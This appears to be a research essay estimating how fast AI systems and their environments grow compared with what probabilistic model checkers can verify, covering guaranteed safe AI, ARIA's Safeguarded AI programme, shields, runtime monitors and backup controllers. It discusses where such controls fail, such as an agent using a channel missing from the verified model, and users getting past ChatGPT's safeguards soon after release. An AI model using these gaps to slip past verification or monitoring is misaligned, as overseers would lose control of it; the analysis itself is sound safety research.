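possible values, or about 16,600 bits. That is already more than 10^3000 times the StarCraft estimate, for a text of perhaps 750 words. Nearly all of these histories are reachable if users can submit any tokens they like. An ordinary text box rules some of them out, because the program that splits text into tokens always splits the same text in the same way.

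Each token adds about 16.6 bits, so the number of bits grows in proportion to the length of the context window. Rickard's *The Context Length Observation* lists windows of 512 tokens for GPT-1 in 2018, 2,048 for GPT-3 in 2020 and 8,192 for the first version of GPT-4 in 2023. Growth then became much faster, and Epoch AI finds that the longest windows grew by about 30x a year from mid-2023. The longest window in its data is 10 million tokens, for Meta's Llama 4 Scout from April 2025.

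This rate hasn't lasted. At 30x a year, the longest context window would have passed 800 million tokens by July 2026. Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Muse Spark Open all have windows of about one million tokens. Willison, a software developer, reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had made a window of that size generally available for Claude Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already offered two million in May 2024.

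Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens and a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, so a full window has about 10^(5.46 million) possible values and takes about 18 million bits to specify. That is about 570 times the 32,000 bits for GPT-3, so the number of bits has grown almost threefold a year.

A model with a long context window may not be able to use all of it. On two benchmarks, Epoch AI measured how long an input could be before accuracy fell below 80%. The limit was about 460 tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which has a window of 10 million, and about 877,000 for the best version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The whole window still matters when counting states, because even a token that the model handles badly can change its output.

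### The length of agents' tasks

An agent can work on a task whose history is longer than its context window. When Moonshot AI tested Kimi K3 on BrowseComp, the test software shortened the history whenever it reached 300,000 tokens. The model scored 91.2% this way, compared with 90.4% using the full window and no shortening. Files and notes can also carry information from one part of a task to the next, so the window doesn't limit the size of the whole system's state.

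METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put it at no less than 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

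From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, the time horizon grew by a factor of at least 274 in about three years, doubling at least once every four and a half months. The rate depends on the starting point, so in January 2026 METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 but about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

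Longer tasks allow more possible histories, although the time horizon is not itself a count of states. If an agent chooses one of 100 actions at each step, there are 100^n possible sequences of n steps, and specifying one takes about 6.6n bits. Ten times as many steps therefore require ten times as many bits, even if each step is no more complicated.

The table gives the growth rates as of November 2026:

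| Series | Period | From and to | Growth | Agreed measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, all models in Epoch's study | 2018–2022 | 3 × 10^7 to 2 × 10^12 | About 8x a year | Yes |
| Total parameters, largest published | January 2021 – July 2026 | 1.6 to 2.8 trillion | About 11% a year (Omdia: 5% since 2021) | Yes, but closed models are undisclosed |
| Active parameters, largest published | 2020–2026 | 175 to 104 billion, with a peak of 540 billion in 2022 | No growth | Yes, but closed models are undisclosed |
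| Training compute | 2020–2026 | About 10,000-fold increase | 5x a year (4x to 6x) | Yes, but mostly from estimates |
| Longest context window | Mid-2023 – April 2025 | 32,000 to 10 million tokens | About 30x a year | Yes |
| Context windows of leading models | April 2025 – October 2026 | Mostly about 1 million tokens | Little or none | Yes |
| Possible contexts, GPT-3 to Kimi K3 | 2020–2026 | 32,000 to 18 million bits | Almost 3x a year | Yes, for possible values |
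| Time horizon of agents | March 2023 – May 2026 | 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours | Doubling at least every 4.5 months | METR's own measure, unreliable above 16 hours |
| Board and video games | 2013–2019 | 566 bits (Go) to 5,600 bits (StarCraft) | Fixed sizes, no growth rate | Only for Go |
| Computer-use environments | 2024–2026 | Tens of billions of bits | Unknown | No |
| Open internet | 2025–2026 | – | Unknown | No |
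| Learned world models | 2025–2026 | – | Unknown | No |

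## Does a larger AI system need a larger verified model?

Adding parameters to an AI system doesn't by itself add states to the model that a verifier has to check. A proof about the network's own computation gets harder as the network grows. But the difficulty of proving how a system behaves in a modelled environment depends far more on its memory than on its parameter count, and the difficulty of checking its plans depends on how much of the world they can affect.

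### The network's own computation

A proof about a network usually covers its outputs for every input in some region. For example, it may show that an image classifier gives the same label as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Research groups test their tools for producing such proofs in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists networks with from about 100 parameters to about 138 million. The largest is an image classifier with about 150,000 input values, used in 18 of the competition's 3,618 problems. Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many parameters as this classifier. Even a complete proof of this kind would cover only the network's output, not what happens once a robot or a computer acts on it.

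### A trained policy in a modelled environment

To find out how often a system causes an accident, a verifier needs a model of its surroundings, such as an MDP. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, and a trained network can serve as the policy if it always picks the same action in the same state. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool that builds this chain and passes it to the model checker Storm. It works roughly like this:

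1. Give the network the starting state and record the action it picks.
2. Look up in the MDP where that action can lead, and add any new states to the chain.
3. Repeat both steps for every new state until there are none left.
4. Have Storm compute the required probability on the finished chain.

The program queries the network once per reachable state and never has to analyse its parameters.

The chain can be much smaller than the MDP because it leaves out states that can be reached only through actions the policy doesn't choose. Suppose every state offers ten actions, and each action can lead to two new states. Five steps from the start, the MDP has up to 20^5 = 3.2 million states, while the chain has at most 2^5 = 32. In the tests in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), the full MDPs had more states and transitions than the chains, so a program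 that builds the full MDP runs out of memory sooner.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) gives a simplified example with four states: a starting state, an intermediate state, survival and death. From the starting state, one treatment leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to the intermediate state with probability 0.7. The other leads to the intermediate state with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. From the intermediate state, the patient survives with probability 0.8. The overall probability of survival is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 under a policy that picks the first treatment and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 under one that picks the second.

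The real benchmark comes from about 17,000 patient records. Each action sets the doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, and the network receives 47 numbers that describe the patient. The MDP is small enough for Storm to check in full, so Gross could compute the best survival probability that any policy can achieve, and his trained policy achieved it. But when he tested which inputs affected its choices, it relied mainly on earlier doses and much less on how the patient's condition was changing. He suspects that it learned a shortcut that could fail on patients outside the data.

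### What it costs to query a large network

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Storm in the same way with a language model as the policy. The cost of doing this with a very large model is easy to estimate. A network performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. If a trillion-parameter network gives each decision as a single token, it needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per state. For 10^8 states, about the most that PRISM's default method can handle on a typical PC, the total is

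10^8 × 2 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^20 operations

Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took nearly 50,000 times as many operations. The network also has to read a description of each state. If each description is 1,000 tokens long, the total rises to about 2 × 10^23 operations, which is still only a fiftieth of that training run. A network ten times as large would need ten times as many operations per query, but the limit on the number of states would stay the same.

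Language models usually sample their tokens at random, which makes the chain larger because the program has to follow every action with a positive probability. The chain may grow to the size of the whole MDP. Always taking the most likely action avoids this, but the proof then covers only a system that also does so when deployed.

### Memory

The estimate fails for an agent that remembers what has happened. Such an agent can act differently in the same state depending on its history, so the history has to be counted as part of the state. If each step can turn out in two ways, there are 2^n possible histories of n steps. That is about 134 million histories after 27 steps, more than the 10^8 queries above, and about 10^30 after 100 steps.

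A limit on the memory helps only if it is very tight. Suppose the agent can carry a fixed number of bits of notes from one step to the next. Each bit can double the number of states:

| Notes | States, at most | Operations, one token per decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^8 | 2 × 10^20 |
| 10 bits | 10^11 | 2 × 10^23 |
| 20 bits | 10^14 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 100 bits | 10^38 | 3 × 10^50 |

With 20 bits of memory, the computation needed approaches that of Grok 4's training run, the largest run with a published estimate, and a list with one value per state would take up about 840 TB. Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text, while a full context window of Kimi K3 takes about 18 million bits. An agent may use only a few of the possible notes, so the program might find fewer states. Even so, a developer who wants a proof of this kind would do better to give a large network a tiny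 memory.

### Proofs that hold for any agent

A verifier can avoid querying the network by proving that a requirement holds under every policy. By a standard theorem, no policy with memory is more likely to reach a bad state in a finite MDP than the worst memoryless policy. An upper bound on that probability over all memoryless policies therefore applies to an agent of any size with any amount of memory, and still applies after the developer replaces the agent with a newer one.

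The disadvantage is that the bound assumes the worst choice in every state. For example, the message sender with two channels fails its limit of 0.03 because of the worse channel, even if the actual agent would never use it. A shield can solve this. Gross describes it as a separate program that checks each action the agent picks and replaces any that could violate the safety requirement. If the shield blocks the worse channel, the probability of loss is 0.022 whatever the agent does.

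The computation this proof requires depends only on the Markov decision process (MDP), not on the network. But the shield needs access to the current state, and the MDP has to include every action the agent can take. If a capable agent finds a channel that isn't in the MDP, the proof doesn't cover it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious version of this idea, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It combines a world model, a safety specification that defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier that provides the proof or the bound on risk. If neither is available, the verifier may give an estimate of a bound that becomes reliable with enough computation. Ideally, the public would help decide how much risk the specification allows.

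They mainly argue that testing can't provide this kind of assurance for advanced systems. They write that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They compare AI today to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

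The definition of a world model doesn't mention the size of the AI system. The model has to include every relevant effect, so its size depends on what the system can affect and for how long. A network that controls a robot in a warehouse with 100 shelves might need a model of a little over 100 bits. If the same network can also access the internet, the model may have to include servers and people. More capable systems will probably need larger models in practice, because people will give them broader tasks.

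*In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests ways to keep verification manageable. An operator could approve a system for a short period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode if the verifier doesn't approve the next period in time. Another design pairs an advanced controller with a more cautious backup. The verifier then only has to prove that, for the next couple of steps, the advanced controller stays in states from which the backup can restore safety. If each step has ten outcomes, there are 100 possible paths over two steps and 10^100 over 100 steps. The backup still needs a proof that it works over the long term, but it can be much simpler than the AI system.

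The same essay proposes a way to limit systems that might hide messages in their answers. The verifier would require a proof that the answer is correct and that no other answer is. The system could then only give that answer or decline, so a system of any size would have at most one bit of influence.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to put this approach into practice. It began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. Ammann has taken over as director from Dalrymple, who was the first director and is now the technical adviser. The original plan was to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. Ammann writes in her May 2026 thesis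 that timely international agreement on this has become less likely.

The programme has changed course twice. It first cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI systems and moved £18 million from that part to its verification tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. The programme later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and shifted its applications to cybersecurity, where it is funding eight projects with £22 million. The first-round projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue as planned.

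ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so the change isn't evidence that faithful world models are impossible. But it moves the programme towards software, which is easier to model because its code already defines most of its behaviour. The programme will probably also produce less evidence about models of the physical world than ARIA had planned. Scale is a problem even for software. Ammann writes that the effort of proving things has historically "scaled poorly with system size", and she expects AI tools to change this.

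### Can a simple model be enough?

Engineers often get useful results from models that leave out nearly everything about a system. The 2025 survey by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker includes studies of airbags, pacemakers, satellites and railways. In the airbag study, researchers checked two designs against safety standards and identified the exact causes of the violations. Such a failure model mostly needs to record which components still work, so 20 components need at most 2^20 states, or about a million. For pacemakers, researchers combined a model of the device with a probabilistic model of the heart. But even a narrow question can need a large model. An analysis of the Bluetooth protocol in the survey used several Markov chains with more than 10^10 states each.

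*In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be incomplete as long as it is sound, meaning that everything it implies about the world is true. For example, a model that implies only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees is sound if that is true, and it may be enough to prove that a machine won't overheat. The essay also discusses a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that trained in a simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to simulate, and the researchers approximated it with three extra springs. The robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people in Google DeepMind's tests, but, as the essay acknowledges, nobody had proved a limit on the approximation's error. A robot can win some matches with a model that is good enough on average, but a safety proof also has to cover the worst case.

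In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson doubts that such models can cover the most serious threats from AI. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that internal bugs wouldn't make its landing software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

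Biological threats are much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating it in a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, so simulating one body for a year would take about 10^18 times as much computation, even if human cells were equally simple. The simulation would also need data about the body's initial state. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain would take about 10^22 bits. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the biology needed for such proofs to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

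Some defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that Dickson demands too much. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, points out that a specification can limit the probability of harm, so the approach doesn't require a failure rate of 0%. A reader commenting on Dickson's essay adds that the proposals include narrower guarantees, such as a proof that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens. To prove this, an engineer might only have to show that the machine compares every order with a list of forbidden sequences and refuses any match. That requires a model of the machine but not of the human body. However, the proof wouldn't cover new pathogens that aren't on the list, which are a large part of what worries Dickson.

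Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal with Dalrymple, agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but draws different conclusions, partly because he expects AI systems to become much better at mathematics over the next decade. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but sees little evidence that it will soon help with modelling, which he considers harder. The results on language models and proofs support Dickson so far, because the language models worked on designs that people had already formalised.

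The defenders' better answer to the objection about initial data is that a model can allow a range of values for whatever nobody has measured, so that a proof covers every value in the range. But the wider the range, the less a proof can establish. One reader of *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology. The simplest sound model would allow a person to do anything after reading a message from an AI system, including what the specification forbids, so no message would pass the check. To approve any message, the verifier would have to rule out some reactions, and nobody has a formal theory of people that would justify this. For now, simple models seem promising for machines and software with known parts, but not for systems whose main effects come from what they tell people.

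### Errors in the model

A proof applies to the world only as far as the model is faithful. Suppose that, in each step, the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most δ. Over n steps these errors can add up, so

real risk ≤ proved risk + nδ

If the proved risk is 10^-9, the error per step is 10^-6 and the system runs for 1,000 steps, the real risk could be as high as 0.001, a million times the proved figure. The number of states doesn't directly affect this limit, so a model with a thousand times as many states gives a better guarantee only if the added detail reduces the error per step.

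The exception is a sound model, meaning one whose allowed ranges contain every step the real system takes. A proof about a sound model carries over in full, even if the model is tiny. Engineers have to establish soundness through measurements or from knowledge of how they built the system, because no calculation inside the model can show it. They also have to know that the proof describes the right machine. Dickson points out that the buyer of a DNA synthesiser can't easily confirm that its circuits match those in the proof, and someone using a chatbot over the internet has no way to confirm which system is answering.

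*In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a runtime monitor as a further safeguard. The monitor compares what happens with what the model predicts, and switches to a backup controller if they differ. The guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor tests whether it is, so one critic goes too far in replying that a monitor would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But a monitor can detect an error only after it has had a visible effect, which may be too late if the effect can't be undone.

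A larger model can even be less faithful, because the same data have to support more estimates. Suppose each of the 17,000 records behind the sepsis benchmark contained 100 treatment decisions, or 1.7 million in total. The formula for statistical model checking requires 18,445 observations to estimate one probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, so the records would be enough for about 92 such estimates. A model with 10^8 states and 25 treatments has 2.5 billion combinations of state and treatment, and more than 99.9% of them would not appear in the records. Grouping similar patients into one state provides more data for each estimate but treats patients who differ as if they were the same. Storm can prove that Gross's policy has the best possible survival probability in a model of this kind, but the proof can't show whether the policy would be safe for a patient who doesn't fit the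 groups.

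## If the trends continue, does the gap close or widen?

If a verifier has to check every state of an irregular model, computing power that grows by a constant percentage each year lets it handle only a constant number of additional bits of state each year, so the gap widens for almost any environment that keeps growing. For highly regular models, the gap would close around 2030 according to a simple extrapolation, but that result means very little. If a model of fixed size is enough for a task, the gap can close even while the AI system grows.

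### What a year of growth adds

Value iteration does the same amount of work for every transition in every round. If the number of rounds and the number of transitions per state stay the same, a computer with twice the speed and memory can handle twice as many states, which adds one bit to the size of the state. If capacity grows by a factor of g each year, the state can therefore grow by log₂(g) bits a year.

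The price of AI chips gives one estimate of g. According to Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar*, a dollar spent on these chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. This gives

log₂(1.49) ≈ 0.58 bits a year

The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%. The average also combines growth of about 6% a year until mid-2024 with growth of roughly 100% a year afterwards, as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

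Verification could grow faster than this if people also spent more on it. The last two rows of the table show what would happen if its computing power grew as fast as AI chip sales or as training compute:

| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Bits per year | Extra yes-or-no variables in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06x | Chip performance per dollar, 2023 to mid-2024 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 1.36x | Low end of the confidence interval | 0.44 | 4.4 |
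| 1.49x | Average, 2023 to 2025 | 0.58 | 5.8 |
| 1.66x | High end of the confidence interval | 0.73 | 7.3 |
| 2x | Chip performance per dollar since mid-2024 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 2.5x | Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 1.3 | 13 |
| 5x | Training compute of frontier language models | 2.3 | 23 |

For the verifier's compute to grow 5x a year while chips improve by 1.49x, spending has to rise about 3.4x a year (5/1.49). A budget of $1,000 would become about $180 million after ten years, and the verifier could then handle 23 more variables.

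Growth of 5x a year also can't last very long. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024. If the computing power used for verification grew 5x a year, its share of the total would double every year. Starting from a share of one-millionth, verification would use every new AI chip in the world after about 20 years.

Even the rate of 0.58 bits a year is probably too high for value iteration. Epoch AI uses each chip's specified peak arithmetic speed, and warns that real performance also depends on how fast data can move to and from memory. Value iteration does only one multiplication and one addition for every 12 bytes it fetches from the matrix, so memory speed often limits it. Memory capacity also grew more slowly, increasing 250-fold in the 21 years between Parker's workstation and the largest computer mentioned for QComp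 2023, or 0.38 bits a year. This is only a rough check, because those two computers weren't chosen to represent the market.

### How many variables can an environment gain?

A warehouse with 27 shelves, each full or empty, has 2^27, or about 134 million, states. That is near the limit of PRISM's default method on a typical PC. If the number of states that can be checked grows 1.49x a year, exhaustive checking keeps up with a warehouse that adds one shelf every two years but falls behind if it adds one every year.

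Most additions to an environment cost more than one bit. *Chiefly Symmetric* (2012) gives an example from operating-system code, in which several processes compete for a lock that only one of them can hold at a time. With three processes the model has 67,001 states, and with five it has 198,808,720. The two extra processes add

log₂(198,808,720 / 67,001) ≈ 11.5 bits

or about 5.8 bits each. The time PRISM needed to build the model rose even faster, from four seconds to about 20 hours. With more than five processes, PRISM didn't finish within several days.

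Dividing the bits by the yearly gain shows how long exhaustive checking would take to absorb each addition:

| Addition to the environment | Bits | Years at 1.49x | Years at 5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shelf | 1 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| One process competing for the lock | 5.8 | 10 | 2.5 |
| A robot's position to the millimetre instead of the centimetre | 6.6 | 12 | 2.9 |
| One token in Kimi K3's context window | 17.3 | 30 | 7.4 |

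A full context window of Kimi K3 takes about 18 million bits. If the input size that can be checked exhaustively keeps growing by 2.3 bits a year, it would take almost eight million years to reach 18 million bits.

So far these examples assume that an environment gains a few variables at a time. Many environments grow by a percentage instead, as a company does when it adds 10% more servers every year. If an environment has b bits and grows by a fraction r a year, it gains r × b bits in the next year. Exhaustive checking keeps pace only while

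r × b ≤ log₂(g), or b ≤ log₂(g) / r

| Growth of the environment | Largest environment that 1.49x keeps pace with | Largest that 5x keeps pace with |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 58 bits | 232 bits |
| 10% a year | 5.8 bits | 23 bits |
| 50% a year | 1.2 bits | 4.6 bits |

An environment with 100 variables that grows by 10% a year gains 10 variables in the first year and 11 in the second. For exhaustive checking to keep up, computing power would have to grow 1,024-fold in the first year and another 2,048-fold in the second. No constant growth rate in computing power is enough in the long run. This is the main reason to expect the gap to widen under exhaustive checking, and it doesn't depend on the exact price of chips.

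A very large investment could move the starting point, but not by much when we count in bits. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so that many would hold 1.2 × 10^17 bytes. A sparse matrix with ten transitions per state, plus one list of values, takes 132 bytes per state. This leaves room for

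1.2 × 10^17 / 132 ≈ 9 × 10^14 states

or about 50 bits. The whole data centre could store a model of a warehouse with 50 shelves.

Running value iteration on so many chips would also require software that doesn't exist yet. Gargiani, Sieber and colleagues (2025), in *Inside madupite*, present a solver that spreads an MDP across a computing cluster. They believe it is the only solver that can efficiently compute exact solutions for MDPs too large for a laptop, but they describe its range as "millions of states". It also minimises a total cost in which later costs count for less, whereas most of the tools in this comparison compute the probability of reaching a bad state.

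### What the record says about the rate

Hardware prices show how fast the limit could rise, but the published record gives a different picture. Parker computed a probability on a model with 7.6 billion states in 2002, and PRISM's highest figure is 10^11 states. The gain is

log₂(10^11 / (7.6 × 10^9)) ≈ 3.7 bits

PRISM's figure is undated. If it describes what the tool can do in 2026, this growth took 24 years, at 0.15 bits a year, or only 11% more states each year. If it dates from 2010, for example, the rate was 0.46 bits a year up to then, and growth since then is unknown.

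A dated result would be a better endpoint. In 2015, Hartmanns and Hermanns published a program that keeps the model on disk. It analysed an MDP with 3.5 billion states in less than eight hours, using at most 2 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk space. Parker's record has more than twice as many states, but the 2015 program stored the model's transitions one by one, so it didn't need the kind of regularity that made the coin protocol easy for decision diagrams.

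With so few results, the choice of start and end determines the trend:

| Start | End | Change in bits | Bits per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1995: benchmark circuit, small probabilities set to zero (10^27 states) | 2002: coin protocol (7.6 × 10^9) | −57 | −8.1 |
| 1997: asynchronous timed systems (30,000) | 2002: coin protocol | +18 | +3.6 |
| 1997: asynchronous timed systems | 2015: MDP on disk (3.5 × 10^9) | +17 | +0.94 |
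| 2002: coin protocol | 2015: MDP on disk | −1.1 | −0.09 |
| 2002: Kanban factory, sparse engine (2.5 × 10^6) | 2015: MDP on disk | +10.4 | +0.80 |
| 2002: coin protocol | PRISM's lower figure (10^10), read as 2026 | +0.4 | +0.02 |
| 2002: coin protocol | PRISM's upper figure (10^11), read as 2026 | +3.7 | +0.15 |

If the trend from 1997 to 2002 had continued, verifiable model size would have grown by another 86 bits by 2026, to about 10^36 states. The highest figure PRISM reports is 10^25 times smaller.

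Parker's sparse engine and the 2015 program are probably the fairest comparison, because both store the transitions explicitly. But much of the gain comes from more storage. Parker's workstation had 512 MB of memory, and 30 GB of disk space is about 60 times as much, which accounts for 5.9 of the 10.4 bits gained. The other 4.5 bits come from using fewer bytes per state. Hartmanns and Hermanns report that compression reduced the disk space by up to a factor of ten, and their model may also have had fewer transitions per state than the factory model. Later researchers can't repeat these gains by moving to disk or compressing the files a second time.

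Researchers also tend to report the largest model that suits their method, so records can rise or fall without any change in what a typical user can check. Parker's largest factory model and his coin protocol were checked on the same workstation with different engines, and they differ in size by 9.4 bits, as much as 16 years of progress in chip prices would add. If the trend started from his largest proof that a probability equals 1, on a model of 45 bits, it would be another 13 bits lower.

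The data therefore can't support a precise growth rate, but they rule out sustained growth of several bits a year since 2002, unless someone has checked far larger models without publishing the results. None of the positive rates since 2002 exceeds 0.80 bits a year, well below the 2.3 bits a year that verification would gain at 5x growth.

### Why the curve for regular models doesn't carry over

Without probabilities, the largest counts rose from 66 bits in 1990 to 2,083 bits for the thousand dining philosophers in 2001. Two ways of extending this trend to 2026 give completely different results:

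- At a constant number of bits a year, the gain is (2,083 − 66) / 11 ≈ 183 bits a year. The count in 2026 would be about 6,700 bits, which is more than the 5,600 bits estimated for StarCraft.
- At a constant percentage, the number of bits grows by (2,083 / 66)^(1/11) ≈ 1.37 a year. The count in 2026 would be about five million bits. It would pass Kimi K3's 18 million bits around 2030, and the contents of a disk with 10 GB of free space by about 2057.

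Adding one more result also changes the direction of the trend. The arithmetic circuit of 1994 had over 4,300 bits, so the count rose by more than 1,000 bits a year before 1994 and fell by about 320 a year afterwards. It fell because the researchers tested different systems and could each choose how large to make them, not because the tools got worse.

Such counts are out of reach for models in general. The 390 KB of memory used for the thousand philosophers has about 3.2 million bits, so it has 2^(3.2 million) possible settings, and each setting can describe at most one set of states. With 22 yes-or-no variables there are about 4.2 million states. Each state can be inside or outside a set, so there are 2^(4.2 million) different sets. Most of these sets therefore have no description that fits in 390 KB, whether the program uses decision diagrams or any other method, including those not yet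 invented.

The 10^627 states of the dining philosophers problem fit in memory because they form one of the rare sets with a short description. For an arbitrary set, doubling the memory allows only one more variable, as it does in exhaustive checking.

Real systems lie somewhere between the two extremes. When the number of philosophers rises tenfold, the diagram's size also rises about tenfold. In the lock model from *Chiefly Symmetric*, adding two processes increased the diagram from 32,772 nodes to 7,632,342, a factor of 233. The number of states rose almost 3,000-fold, so the diagram captured some of the model's regularity, but it still grew about 15-fold with each added process.

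With probabilities, regularity is even harder to find. Parker's MTBDD engine ran out of memory on a server model of only 16 bits.

Engineers can sometimes recover regularity that a careless description hides. For *Breaking the Limits of Redundancy Systems Analysis* (2019), researchers automatically generated Markov chains for systems with built-in protection against errors. PRISM couldn't build even single chains because it ran out of memory or was still working after several days. The researchers then found the points where the program would overwrite a stored value before reading it again, and reset the value there to merge states that differed only in useless data. They also added the protection mechanisms step by step and reordered the variables as the model grew.

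Reordering doesn't require changing PRISM. *Iterative Variable Reordering* (2020) explains that PRISM tests variables in the order the model's source code declares them, so a program can reorder them by rewriting the source. Such improvements can make a large difference to one model, but once it has a good order and no useless data, there is little left to gain.

### A model that stays the same size

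The calculation changes if the model's size depends on a task instead of on the AI system. Any steady growth in capacity will eventually be enough for a model of fixed size. If a tool can handle b₀ bits today and the task needs b bits, the wait is

(b − b₀) / log₂(g) years

| Size of the task's model | From 10^8 states at 1.49x | From 10^8 states at 5x | From 10^11 states at 1.49x | From 10^11 states at 5x |
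|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | none | none | none | none |
| 30 bits | 6 years | 1.5 years | none | none |
| 40 bits | 23 years | 6 years | 6 years | 1.5 years |
| 50 bits | 41 years | 10 years | 23 years | 6 years |
| 100 bits | 128 years | 32 years | 110 years | 27 years |

The columns that start from 10^11 states apply only to models as regular as PRISM's best case studies. The 100-bit row holds only if 5x growth continues for longer than the supply of chips would probably allow. But the gap could close within a few years for a model slightly beyond today's limit.

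Reducing the model is usually quicker than waiting for cheaper chips. PRISM advises users to shrink unnecessarily large variable ranges, leave out details that don't affect the property, and use a formula in place of any variable that can be calculated from the others. Each yes-or-no variable removed saves a 1.7-year wait for chip prices to fall.

PRISM also describes a case in which the modeller has to trade size against accuracy. In a continuous-time Markov chain every delay is random, so the chain can't represent a timer that always takes exactly one second. A modeller can approximate the timer with k short random delays in a row. Their total typically varies by about 1/√k of its average, which is 32% with ten delays and 3% with 1,000. But 1,000 delays make the model about 1,000 times as large, an increase of ten bits, or 17 years of growth at 1.49x a year. If the property holds even with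 a less accurate timer, the modeller doesn't need the larger model.

Better algorithms can also remove part of a task's state space from the calculation. For a requirement such as "the message arrives within 1,000 milliseconds", the model needs a clock, which can multiply the number of states by about 1,000. Hartmanns and Hermanns report that their program completely neutralises this increase. Because the clock never runs backwards, the program can work from the latest time to the earliest without returning to a partition, provided each partition contains the states for one clock value.

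The growth of the AI system still matters if the verifier has to query the network for its decision in every state. Suppose the number of operations per query grows by 11% a year, in line with the largest published parameter counts, while chips improve by 49%. The number of queries a fixed budget can buy then grows by a factor of about 1.49/1.11 ≈ 1.34 a year, which adds 0.42 bits a year, so the gap still closes, but more slowly. If parameter counts had continued to grow eightfold a year, as they did from 2018 to 2022, the same budget would lose 2.4 bits a year. A proof that covers every policy avoids the problem because it needs no queries.

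All of this assumes that the task stays fixed, which users may not want. As the time horizon that METR measures for AI agents doubles every few months, developers can offer longer tasks, and customers will probably ask for them. A verifier who needed 30 bits for last year's task might need many more for this year's. Whether the gap closes would then depend mainly on whether the operator is willing to limit what the system does.

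### How much could better algorithms add?

The calculations above rely mostly on better hardware. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) examines how much algorithms can contribute. It compares two imaginary teams using SAT solvers, which many model checkers depend on. One team runs old solvers on a new computer, and the other runs new solvers on an old computer.

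The old computer, from 1999, had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and 1.5 GB of memory. The new one, from 2019, had 2.6 GHz Xeon processors and 128 GB. Three solvers dated from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds per problem on 200 problems, which Fichte and colleagues chose to be hard enough for new solvers but not hopeless for old ones.

| | Old solvers, average solved | New solvers, average solved | Old solvers, solved by at least one | New solvers, solved by at least one |
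|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 53 | 94 | 87 | 124 |
| 2019 computer | 80 | 191 | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old computer solved slightly more problems on average than old solvers on the new one, 94 compared with 80. If we count every problem that at least one solver in a group could solve, the two groups tied at 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have contributed at least as much as hardware.

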